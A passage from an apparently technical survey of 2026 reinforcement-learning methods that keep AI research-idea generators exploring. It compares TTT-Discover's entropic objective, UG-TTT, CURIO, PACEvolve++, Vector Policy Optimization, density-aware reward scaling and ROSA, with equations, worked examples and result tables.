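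*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) shows that GRPO can also broaden a model's proposals. An agent trained with GRPO to write creative research proposals covered a range of research directions 27.8% wider than the base model's. The paper also reports gains in the proposals' predicted impact and originality, but these are not experimental results.

Hu and colleagues' method compares a solution only with others in the same group. In a research loop, an idea that appeared once in every round would therefore still count as rare after hundreds of rounds.

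## TTT-Discover and its successors: training to find one best solution

Training for average reward did not improve the best ideas in Stanford's experiment. TTT-Discover, a method that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in January 2026, trains for the best result instead. During the search, it updates a model's weights using the model's own attempts at a single problem, such as writing the fastest possible program for a GPU. This is called test-time training (TTT). Only the best solution matters, and the trained model is not needed afterwards.

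The main experiments train OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B for 50 steps. At each step, the model writes 64 new solutions based on each of eight earlier ones. A program scores all 512, and one update then changes a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. A run costs about $500.

### The entropic objective

For each starting solution, TTT-Discover maximizes

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] ,$$

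where $R$ is the reward of a new solution and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective favors high rewards. Despite its name, this *entropic objective* does not reward the policy for having high entropy. The advantage of solution $i$ in a group is

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{mean}_j\, e^{\beta R_j}} - 1 .$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, the advantage is proportional to a solution's reward minus the average reward, as in ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows, the best solution gets more of the weight.

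Suppose four proposals score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Score | GRPO advantage | Entropic advantage, $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.71 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.43 | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | +0.43 | −0.57 |
| 0.6 | +0.85 | +2.15 |

GRPO reinforces the two safe proposals combined as much as the best one. The entropic objective makes every proposal except the best less likely. In practice, TTT-Discover compares each proposal with an average of the others, which raises the best proposal's advantage to about +10.1.

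The difference is larger when failures dominate the reward, as in Stanford's nanoGPT task, where GRPO would barely distinguish the best idea from ordinary ones. In a group of 64 ideas where 24 fail, 39 match the original program and one matches the best known result, setting $\beta$ by TTT-Discover's rule would give the best idea an entropic advantage of +10.8 and each ordinary one +0.34.

A fixed $\beta$ is hard to choose. A large value can make training unstable early on, when rewards vary a lot, while a small one has little effect later, when improvements are tiny. At $\beta = 2$, a solution that scores 0.001 higher than another gets only 0.2% more weight. TTT-Discover therefore chooses $\beta$ separately for every group of $N$ solutions, so that the weights are always equally uneven:

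$$q_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}} , \qquad \sum_i q_i \log (N q_i) = \log 2 .$$

This is as uneven as sharing all the weight equally among half the group. In the four-proposal example, the rule sets $\beta$ to about 19.2. If the scores were ten times closer together, $\beta$ would be ten times larger and the advantages would stay the same. Small improvements late in a run can therefore still train the model, but so can score differences that are only measurement noise.

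The method needs graded scores. If solutions can only pass or fail, all successes get the same weight and there is no best one to favor.

Rewarding only new records is too strict. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares several rewards for test-time training on three tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result. Rewarding only new records gave an average score of 0.29, while rewarding any score at or above a 70th-percentile threshold gave 1.03. Records are rare, so a model rewarded only for them probably has too few successes to learn from.

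### Choosing which solution to build on

TTT-Discover keeps an archive of earlier solutions. To choose starting points, it uses a variant of PUCT, the rule by which AlphaZero selects moves:

$$\text{score}(s) = Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)} .$$

$Q(s)$ is the highest reward of any solution the model has written from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if the model has not yet started from it. $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher in the archive. $T$ is the number of starting points used so far, $n(s)$ is the number of those that were $s$ or its descendants, and $c$ is 1. The difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the archive puts the bonus on the same scale as the rewards.

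In TTT-Discover, one excellent descendant is enough to make a solution worth building on, whereas AlphaZero's $Q$ is an average. Using a solution also lowers the bonus of all its ancestors, and the eight starting points in a step never include both a solution and its ancestor. These two rules stop a single line of related solutions from taking over the search.

The pressure to explore weakens as the archive grows. The archive keeps the two best new solutions from each starting point, so it gains up to 16 per step. At that rate, an unused top-ranked solution gets an exploration bonus of about 11% of the reward range after 10 steps and 5% near the end of the run. A solution in the middle of the ranking gets half as much. Late in a search, a new approach therefore has to score nearly as well as the leaders to become a starting point. It may not enter the archive if the same starting point produced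 two higher-scoring solutions.

### Results against other searches

The table compares TTT-Discover with two searches that also generate 25,600 solutions with the same model, but without training it. Best-of-25,600 samples solutions independently. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, puts earlier attempts into the prompt.

| Problem | Best human result | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
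|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul GPU program, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| Scheduling contest, millions of points (higher) | 847.7 | 772.4 | – | 848.4 |
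| Removing noise from gene-activity data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set a record on every problem in the table except the second autocorrelation inequality, where AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.9610. It also would have narrowly won a second programming contest, and it matched the best known results on packing circles into a square. In a second GPU contest, its programs were not significantly better than the best human entry.

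TTT-Discover's advantage varied a lot between problems. On Erdős' problem, independent sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve's earlier record of 0.380924. On TriMul, an operation used in protein-structure prediction, independent sampling produced a program that took more than four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's. The comparison with OpenEvolve probably overstates TTT-Discover's advantage, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing its answer.

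### What training and reuse each contribute

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the TriMul search with parts of the method removed. The table gives the runtime of the best program from each version, measured with their own evaluator.

| Training objective | Choice of starting solution | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 2$ | PUCT | 1,484 |
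| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| No training | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | Best so far, with 10% random choices | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | No reuse | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No reuse | 5,329 |
| No training | No reuse | 5,352 |

Reusing solutions had the largest effect. Without reuse, training with the adaptive entropic objective improved the runtime by only 1.5%. An untrained model that reused solutions reached 2,061 microseconds. Adding training for average reward cut that runtime by 4%, while training with the adaptive entropic objective instead cut it by 42%. The objective therefore matters a lot, but only when each attempt can build on earlier ones.

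PUCT did modestly better than the simpler way of choosing starting solutions, partly because the simpler version found a good program early by luck. Too little exploration caused more trouble in early experiments on other problems than it did here. These results cover one problem, and further tuning could narrow the gaps between the versions.

### Whether the search still narrows

The entropic objective does not reward variety, and it can penalize alternatives more than GRPO does. In the four-proposal example, the two proposals that scored 0.5 have positive advantages under GRPO but negative ones under the entropic objective, although either could be the first rough version of a better approach. The archive may keep these proposals, but the model becomes less likely to write others like them.

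Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, measured this on four of TTT-Discover's math problems. They used a list of text patterns to sort the correct programs into families by algorithm. With TTT-Discover's objective, the entropy of the families fell to an average of 0.65 bits by the last of six training rounds, and one family made up 82% to 93% of the programs.

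Their own method, UG-TTT, adds a bonus for solutions that the model has not yet learned to judge. High entropy alone does not identify these, because a model can be uncertain simply because several continuations are equally good. UG-TTT therefore trains five LoRA adapters on the same base model and measures how much their predictions for the next token disagree:

$$\text{MI}_t = H(\bar p_t) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_{k,t}) .$$

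Here $p_{k,t}$ is adapter $k$'s prediction at token $t$, $\bar p_t$ is the average of the five predictions, and $H$ is entropy.

If two adapters both give tokens A and B a 50% chance each, the average prediction and each adapter's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one adapter is certain of A and the other of B, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each adapter's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. A bonus based on the entropy of the average prediction would be the same in both cases.

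Most tokens in a program are routine and the adapters agree on them, so UG-TTT averages the disagreement over only the 7% of tokens in each solution where it is highest. It compares this average with those of the rest of the group and adds the result to the advantage. The bonus gets stronger with $\beta$, which rises as the rewards in a group become more alike. In the four-proposal example, a proposal that scored 0.5 would get a positive advantage if its disagreement were one standard deviation above the group's average.

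### Keeping the adapters apart

The five adapters learn from the same solutions and rewards, so they tend to become copies of one another. In pilot runs, this took two or three rounds. UG-TTT counters this with a term that rewards a high *nuclear norm* (the sum of the singular values) for a matrix that stacks the adapters' input weights.

Suppose two adapters are each a single vector of length 1. If the vectors point the same way, the stacked matrix has singular values of 1.41 and 0, so its nuclear norm, which is their sum, is 1.41. If they are at right angles, the singular values are 1 and 1, and the nuclear norm is 2. Raising the nuclear norm therefore pushes the adapters to respond to different features of the input.

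On the circle-packing problem, removing this term reduced the average disagreement from 0.022 to less than 0.00001, and the search no longer reached the best known result. Riaz and colleagues say the bonus dropped to zero, but their formula divides by the standard deviation within the group, so it may instead have magnified tiny, meaningless differences.

The table shows the entropy of the families in the last round and the best reward during training. Higher is better for all the rewards, because UG-TTT's experiments use the reciprocals of bounds that should be low.

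| Problem | Entropy, TTT-Discover | Entropy, UG-TTT | Best reward, TTT-Discover | Best reward, UG-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.70 | 1.71 | 0.6381 | 0.6406 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.8532 | 0.8563 |
| Circle packing | 0.70 | 1.23 | 2.6302 | 2.6359 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | 0.67 | 1.62 | 2.6174 | 2.6167 |

UG-TTT's entropy averaged 1.42 bits across the four problems. UG-TTT found a better solution on three of them, and some of the best solutions came from families that had nearly disappeared from the other runs. On the first autocorrelation inequality, 18 of UG-TTT's 30 best programs used a formula that appeared in only one of the 30 best found with TTT-Discover's objective.

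UG-TTT's effect on variety is much clearer than its effect on results. The three improvements are all below 0.5%, and each comes from a single run. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the improvement also depended on turning off a feature that cuts the model's reasoning short. With the feature on, UG-TTT reached only 0.8415, less than TTT-Discover's objective value. The researchers turned it off after comparing the two settings on that problem.

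These runs were also far smaller than the original ones, using Qwen3-8B and 384 solutions per problem compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600. At its full budget, TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B reached 0.9472 on the second autocorrelation inequality, well above both results here. The experiment therefore shows that the objective can narrow a search very early, but it does not show how a full-length run would have ended.

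Smaller groups may have made the narrowing worse. UG-TTT's experiments used groups of 8 instead of 64. If one solution scores higher than the others and the others all score the same, the adaptive rule gives the best one 31% of the weight in a group of 64, but 63% in a group of 8.

### CURIO: a bonus for surprising tokens

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an exploration bonus at TTT-Discover's full budget of 25,600 solutions. A second network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token. When the model samples a token other than its most likely one, CURIO rewards that token if the prediction is worse than usual and penalizes it if the prediction is better than usual. The bonus shrinks over the run to a tenth of its initial strength.

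The table shows averages over three runs for the smallest and largest models. The control is the same training without the bonus.

| Problem | Control, 8B | CURIO, 8B | Control, 235B | CURIO, 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380995 | 0.380932 | 0.380918 | 0.380880 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50546 | 1.50513 | 1.50376 | 1.50315 |
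| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9463 | 0.9481 | 0.9562 | 0.9588 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.4935 | 1.4846 | 1.4561 | 1.4549 |
| Matrix with the largest determinant (higher) | 0.5809 | 0.6048 | 0.7846 | 0.9284 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |

CURIO improved on the control wherever there was room to improve, including in removing noise from gene-activity data. Most of the gains on the math problems were small, but the determinant of the best matrix rose by 18% with the largest model. The paper gives only averages, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences could be chance.

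The bonus also needs tuning. Feng and colleagues tried three strengths with a 14-billion-parameter model and kept the best one for most of the problems. The strongest did worse than no bonus on some problems. Choosing the strength on the same problems gives CURIO some advantage over the control, at least for that model.

CURIO's programs were generally more varied than the control's, but the measure compares only their length, number of lines and characters used. On Erdős' problem, the control's score on this measure averaged 290 in the first quarter of training, 206 in the third and 331 in the last. The score did not fall steadily, unlike the count of algorithm families in the UG-TTT experiment. The two results are compatible because programs can vary in length and formatting while using the same algorithm, much as the wording of Alibaba's proposals stayed varied while their methods narrowed.

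### PACEvolve++: learning from small groups

A full TTT-Discover run tests 512 solutions per step, which is impractical if each test means training a model for up to 20 minutes. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of only eight and splits the work between two models. A small "advisor", the only one trained, proposes ideas, checks whether they are new and selects one to test, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the code. When small models had to write the code themselves, it often failed, so the reward depended as much on coding ability as on the quality of the idea.

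PACEvolve++ changes what it rewards over the course of a search. At first, it compares each score with the group's average, which teaches the advisor which kinds of ideas tend to work. Later, most candidates are small variations on a good program, and the method gradually shifts to rewarding each proposal for how much it raises the best score in a random subset of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}} \sum_{\substack{|I| = k \\ i \in I}} \Big( \max_{j \in I} R_j - \max_{j \in I \setminus \{i\}} R_j \Big) .$$

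The sum covers every subset $I$ that contains proposal $i$ and has $k$ members, where $k$ is half the group size in these experiments. For four proposals that scored 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, there are six pairs. The best proposal raises the maximum by 0.6 in one pair and by 0.1 in two others, so it gets 0.8/6, or 0.133. Each proposal that scored 0.5 raises the maximum in only one pair, by 0.5, and gets 0.083. The proposal that scored 0 gets 0. After normalization, the advantages are −1.57, +0.17, +0.17 and +1.22. This favors the best proposal more than GRPO does, but it still slightly encourages the two that scored 0.5.

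Yan and colleagues compared ways of training the advisor on three tasks: distributing work across GPUs, recommending videos and predicting how mutations affect proteins. The table shows combined scores for an 8-billion-parameter advisor, calculated from the results they report for each measure.

| Training signal | Distributing work | Recommending videos | Predicting mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
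| PACEvolve++ | 0.273 | 0.127 | 0.649 |
| GRPO | 0.267 | 0.122 | 0.618 |
| Best of a subset throughout | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.622 |
| TTT-Discover's entropic objective | 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.617 |

PACEvolve++ had the highest score on all three, and again with a 4-billion-parameter advisor. Rewarding the best of a subset from the start made the advisor's entropy fall almost continuously, from about 1.0 to below 0.4. With the entropic objective, either entropy collapsed repeatedly or training broke down.

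The comparison took only TTT-Discover's objective and applied it to groups of eight, where a single good result can receive most of the weight, so it does not test the method as a whole. Each run was also too expensive to repeat, so the small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance. The entropy figures are more informative, and suggest that training for the best result can itself narrow exploration early if it begins before the model has compared different kinds of ideas.

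Other projects from 2026 also train a small model to direct a stronger one. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to guide a fixed model that writes the solutions. It chooses starting points with PUCT. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the harness, the program that organizes the search.

### Policies for one problem and policies that last

TTT-Discover starts every problem with the original model, so narrowing can harm only the search in which it happens. If the model settles on one approach at step 40 of 50, the search loses some variety in its last ten steps, and by then concentrating on the best approach may well be right. Settling early is more serious, because the model may not yet have tried the approach that would have produced the best solution.

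When the same policy is trained on one problem after another, its loss of exploration accumulates. In the five-direction example, systems code makes up 1% of proposals, so a search of 25,600 proposals would include about 256 of them at that rate. Suppose training on each problem halves this share. If the policy is reset before each problem, every search starts at 1%. If the same policy continues through ten problems, the share falls to about 0.001%, and another search of the same size would have only a 22% chance of including even one systems proposal.

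An approach that a policy learns on one problem can also be wrong for the next. In the TriMul search, moving data in and out of memory was the bottleneck, and the best programs saved time by combining operations. A model that had learned to favor combining operations could waste many attempts doing so in a program limited by arithmetic.

Starting afresh also discards everything the model has learned about searching. This is acceptable when 25,600 attempts cost $500, but much less so when each attempt is an experiment that takes hours. A research policy would be of little use if it had to relearn from scratch which ideas tend to work.

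One compromise is to store what the search learns outside the model's weights. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and saves lessons from evaluated attempts in a memory that guides later ones. It reports that this is more efficient than test-time training. Ma and colleagues found that harnesses developed with a small model also worked with stronger ones, so a useful way of searching can be kept when the model is replaced. A memory or harness can still steer every later search toward the same approach, but researchers can undo this by removing it, just as they can remove earlier ideas from the prompts in Stanford's evolutionary search.

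## Vector Policy Optimization: training for a varied set of proposals

Under some training objectives, the best possible policy produces only a narrow range of answers, so more computation and better sampling can't prevent narrowing. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), which researchers at MIT and elsewhere published in May 2026, changes the objective so that a varied set of answers can score higher than copies of the best one. Two other recent approaches also change the objective, one by sampling proposals in proportion to their reward and the other by treating the reward as uncertain.

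### What ordinary objectives aim for

Suppose one direction earns a reward of 0.9 and another earns 0.8. Moving probability from the second to the first always raises the expected reward, so the best policy never proposes the second. If both earn 0.9, every split of probability between them has the same expected reward, including a split that drops one entirely.

A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes this. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum implies that the best policy proposes any two options in the ratio

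$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta} .$$

If the reference model proposes two equally good directions in a ratio of 9 to 1, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for any $\beta$. If the rarer direction earns 0.1 more and $\beta$ is 0.05, its weight grows by a factor of 7.4 and its share rises from 10% to about 45%. The table shows the rarer direction's share for other values.

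| Lead of the rarer direction | $\beta$ = 0.05 | $\beta$ = 0.01 | $\beta$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 8.3% | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 11.9% | 23.2% | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 45.1% | 99.96% | nearly 100% |

With a weak penalty, a difference of 0.01 is enough to eliminate either direction. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings often make the optimal policy narrow, so training that works as intended can cause a collapse.

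They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model favored before training. The formula predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s won't change, so the training process must have caused some of this collapse.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one explanation. A neural network may be unable to match the ideal policy exactly, and if the KL penalty is weak, avoiding errors then improves the training objective more than staying close to the reference does. Suppose the network can either spread its probability over all the correct answers and be right 98% of the time, or concentrate on one and be right 99% of the time. If concentrating adds 2 to the KL term, it scores higher on the objective whenever $\beta$ is below 0.005.

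GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every good answer a bonus. The bonus is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times less likely the answer is, under the reference, than the most likely good answer in the batch. In the 9-to-1 example with a $\beta$ of 0.05, the rarer direction gets a bonus of 0.11, which makes the two directions equally likely. With it, many runs on the integer task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

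The bonus balances individual texts, which is less useful for research ideas. If one direction has 100 good phrasings and another has only one, the first still gets 100 times the share.

### Scoring a set of answers

*Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model works inside a search, training should teach it to propose a varied set of competent candidates and leave the choice among them to the search. It defines variety using the separate measurements that many rewards combine. For example, a program might have to pass 20 tests, and the usual reward is the share it passes. VPO keeps the 20 results separate, as a vector $r(y)$.

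The model writes three answers in one output, so it can see the earlier ones while writing the next. VPO then draws random weights $w$ for the measurements, finds the best answer under those weights, and averages over many draws:

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y \in S}\; w^{\top} r(y)\Big] .$$

Suppose research proposals get one score for speed and one for memory use. Proposal A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for memory use, B scores 0.1 and 0.9, and C scores 0.6 on both. C is the best when the two scores are weighted equally, so ordinary training would converge on it. Under VPO, a set of three copies of C scores 0.60, a set of A and B scores 0.70, and a set of all three proposals scores 0.71.

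GRPO compares the set scores of different outputs and applies a single advantage to each whole output, so a weak answer can get a higher advantage because of good answers in the same output. The experiments use 100 draws of the weights, which adds almost no computation because each answer needs measuring only once.

The score can give a compromise no credit. If one proposal scores 1 and 0 on two qualities and another scores 0 and 1, a third that scores 0.49 on both is not the best under any weights. It therefore adds nothing to the set's score, even though someone who needs both qualities might prefer it.

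### Results on four benchmarks

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested VPO on four tasks with small Qwen3 models:

- **Maze:** The model plans a route to an exit, with separate scores for reaching it, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. No route within the step limit can reach both the gold corner and the diamond corner.
- **MuSiQue:** The model answers questions that require combining facts from two to four paragraphs. It gets a score for citing each paragraph and one for the answer.
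- **EUREQA:** The model works out five hidden names from a chain of clues, with one score per name.
- **ToolRL:** The model calls software tools, with scores for the format, the choice of tool, and the names and values of the inputs.

The table shows the expected score of the best answer among 3 or 30, using the fixed weights that GRPO trained on. Max@k, another comparison method, trains the model to raise the score of the best of four separate answers under the same weights.

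| | Maze | MuSiQue | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best of 3 | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.212 | 0.921 |
| VPO, best of 3 | 0.512 | 0.742 | 0.213 | 0.897 |
| GRPO, best of 30 | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| Max@k, best of 30 | 0.577 | 0.802 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| VPO, best of 30 | 0.593 | 0.832 | 0.279 | 0.952 |
| Untrained model, best of 30 | 0.714 | 0.423 | 0.153 | 0.123 |

On every task, VPO did better relative to GRPO with 30 answers than with 3. On MuSiQue, its lead grew from 0.031 to 0.104, and on ToolRL it went from 0.024 behind to 0.027 ahead. GRPO gained little from more answers because its answers were nearly identical. Its 30 answers to a MuSiQue question had 1.3 different sets of scores on average, compared with 3.3 for VPO and 4.0 for the untrained model.

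VPO's advantage over Max@k is smaller, and on ToolRL it has none. Much of VPO's gain over GRPO may therefore come from training for the best of several answers, which doesn't require separate scores. Each method was also trained only once per task, so the small differences could be due to chance.

On Maze, the untrained model's best of 30 answers beat that of every trained model. VPO was well ahead of the untrained model with 3 answers and about level with it with 10, so VPO mainly made good routes easier to find. It kept far more variety than GRPO but still lost some routes that the untrained model could find.

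VPO worked better than either of its two parts alone. On MuSiQue, writing three answers under fixed weights gave a best-of-30 score of 0.633, and writing single answers under random weights gave 0.728, the same as GRPO. Tripling GRPO's samples on MuSiQue, so that it tested as many answers as VPO, closed only a little over half of the gap between them in best-of-3 score. A higher sampling temperature didn't close the gap either.

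### The cost in single answers

VPO does somewhat worse than GRPO when the user sees only one answer. In a separate MuSiQue experiment, single answers averaged 0.66 with VPO and 0.74 with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which VPO treated each test as a separate score, GRPO solved more problems with one attempt, but VPO solved more with many.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also ran both programming models inside OpenEvolve, the evolutionary search, for 200 rounds on 32 hard problems. They selected problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. During the search, VPO's model kept solving new problems, while GRPO's stopped improving early. VPO's model also had better programs to start from. In another evaluation on these problems, its best program out of 30 passed 44% of the tests, compared with 26% for GRPO's.

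VPO doesn't help when the same answers score well on every measurement. On UltraFeedback, a set of general user requests, the five scores came from one reward model and had an average correlation of 0.95 across VPO's answers. VPO's single answers scored 0.700, no better than the untrained model's, while GRPO's scored 0.741. VPO's best of 50 only roughly matched GRPO's.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

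Another option is to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. In the five-direction example, systems code would get 31% of proposals (0.9/2.9) and each of the other directions 17%, regardless of their starting shares.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the group to counter the rich-get-richer effect they describe, in which an outcome's own probability multiplies its update. If six of eight answers are A, two are B and all are correct, each A gets 1.33 and each B gets 4, so both outcomes receive a total of 8. A failed answer still gets zero, whereas Hu and colleagues' method penalizes a unique failure more than a common one.

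Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several explanations fit the same data and the full list of valid ones is known. On its three tasks, models trained with GRPO found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid explanations. Models trained with the scaled rewards found 44%, 90% and 61%.

Their results on molecule design are harder to interpret, because much of the reported gain may come from an unusually weak baseline. On one task, their method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules, while REINVENT, the standard method, found about one in 5,000 evaluations. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests, with the same type of reward and the same threshold, REINVENT found 100 such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations.

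Counting outcomes fails for free text because almost every proposal is unique. Each one then makes up the same share of its group, so the method multiplies every reward by the same factor, which GRPO's normalization cancels.

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the count with a measure of how crowded the area around each outcome is. A separate model represents each outcome as a point $y_i$, and the reward becomes

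$$\tilde R_i = \frac{R_i}{\rho_i} , \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right) ,$$

where the width $h$ determines which outcomes count as neighbors. Suppose three optimizer ideas score 0.6 and lie a distance $h$ from one another, while an attention idea scores 0.5 and lies far away. The density is 2.2 for each optimizer idea and 1 for the attention idea, so their rewards become 0.27 and 0.5.

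In a navigation test with four equally good target areas, GRPO sent every path to one area, while the density method sent between 24% and 26% to each. The density method's average reward was lower, at 4.59 compared with 6.96 for GRPO, because sampling in proportion to reward includes the lower-reward slopes around each peak.

The researchers also trained language models to rewrite prompts for an image generator. When the reward only required images to have a similarity of at least 0.20 to the original prompt, the effective number of different images per prompt rose from 9.5 with GRPO to 20.1 for one model. The average similarity fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

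The width needs careful tuning. If it is very small, every outcome seems isolated, and if it is very large, all outcomes seem equally crowded. In both cases, GRPO trains as it would without the correction. In one comparison, the effective number of images was 10.0 at a width of 10, 19.8 at 25 and 12.1 at 30.

### Uncertainty about the reward

A varied policy can also be best when we don't know which reward is right. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward with a range of possible ones. Its method, ROSA, draws a reward function at random and scores a group of independent answers by its best answer under that function.

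Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and each accepts a different answer. With one attempt, the average reward is 0.5 however the model chooses between the answers. With two attempts, the average is still 0.5 if the model always gives the same answer, but rises to 0.75 if it chooses at random each time. Variety therefore raises the average reward only when there are several attempts and the reward function is uncertain.

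If the functions have probabilities $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ and the policy gets $n$ attempts, the best ratio between the answers is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}\right)^{1/(n-1)} .$$

When the two answers have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the policy should give the first answer 80% of the time if it has two attempts, but only 55% of the time if it has eight. This optimum doesn't depend on how often the policy gave each answer at the start of training, though it would with a KL penalty.

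Large groups can make training slow, though. With 64 attempts, a policy that gives the rarer answer 10% of the time already includes it in 99.9% of groups, so it gains almost nothing by giving that answer more often. The paper suggests using fewer than twice as many attempts as there are reward functions.

One experiment used four reward functions for math, each accepting correct solutions in a different length range. Ordinary training mostly produced solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA covered all four ranges with about the same accuracy. ROSA can therefore preserve a chosen kind of variety, though length is much easier to define than a research approach.

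Another experiment is closer to research, where the evaluation may be wrong. Eight judges each accepted one answer to a math problem. Depending on the version of the experiment, only six, three or one of them had the right answer, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA was more accurate than training on the judges' average score or on cautious combinations such as their lowest score.

VPO's set score is a special case of this objective, in which the measurements are known and only their weights are uncertain. Unlike VPO, ROSA samples its answers separately and rewards each one for what it adds to the group.

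### What research proposals would require

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have tested any of these three approaches on research proposals. The closest experiment is Alibaba's correction for method families, which uses fixed labels instead of a density estimate.

VPO would need several measurements that sometimes rank proposals differently. Stanford's executor returned one number per idea, but the same run could also record training time and memory use. Scoring proposals in sets would also reduce the penalty for risky ideas, because a set with one safe idea and two that crash still gets the safe idea's score. Rewarding the best of three ideas on a single measurement would have the same benefit.

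However, VPO measures variety in results rather than methods. It treats two unrelated methods with the same scores as duplicates, but treats two versions of one method as different if one is faster and the other uses less memory. Because each output contains three ideas, a round of 256 experiments also gives GRPO only 85 complete outputs to compare.

Some idea generators already use several scores. *EvoIdeator* (2026) checks ideas against nine criteria, including feasibility and method, but combines the results into one number. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an earlier system, LDC, with separate rewards for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. LDC's developers found trade-offs between these qualities, which VPO needs, but they used the scores to steer individual ideas.

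A density estimate would need a representation that places ideas with similar methods close together. A representation that mostly reflected wording would reward the model for rephrasing the same idea. Comparing ideas with published work isn't enough either, because, as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a thousand ideas can each seem novel against the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

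ROSA would need a believable range of rewards. *TIGER* (2026) comes close to providing one by training a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings of ideas. It then trains a separate idea generator for each researcher, whereas ROSA could train one generator to propose a set of ideas that includes at least one good idea for each researcher.

A generator trained on researchers' ratings could satisfy every researcher with ideas that don't work, because ratings aren't experimental results. Results from models of different sizes would be more reliable, since an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, but they would require several experiments per idea. A panel of AI judges would take fewer resources, but if the judges share a preference, as Owkin's may have done for CXCR4, training won't reward the policy for proposing anything else.
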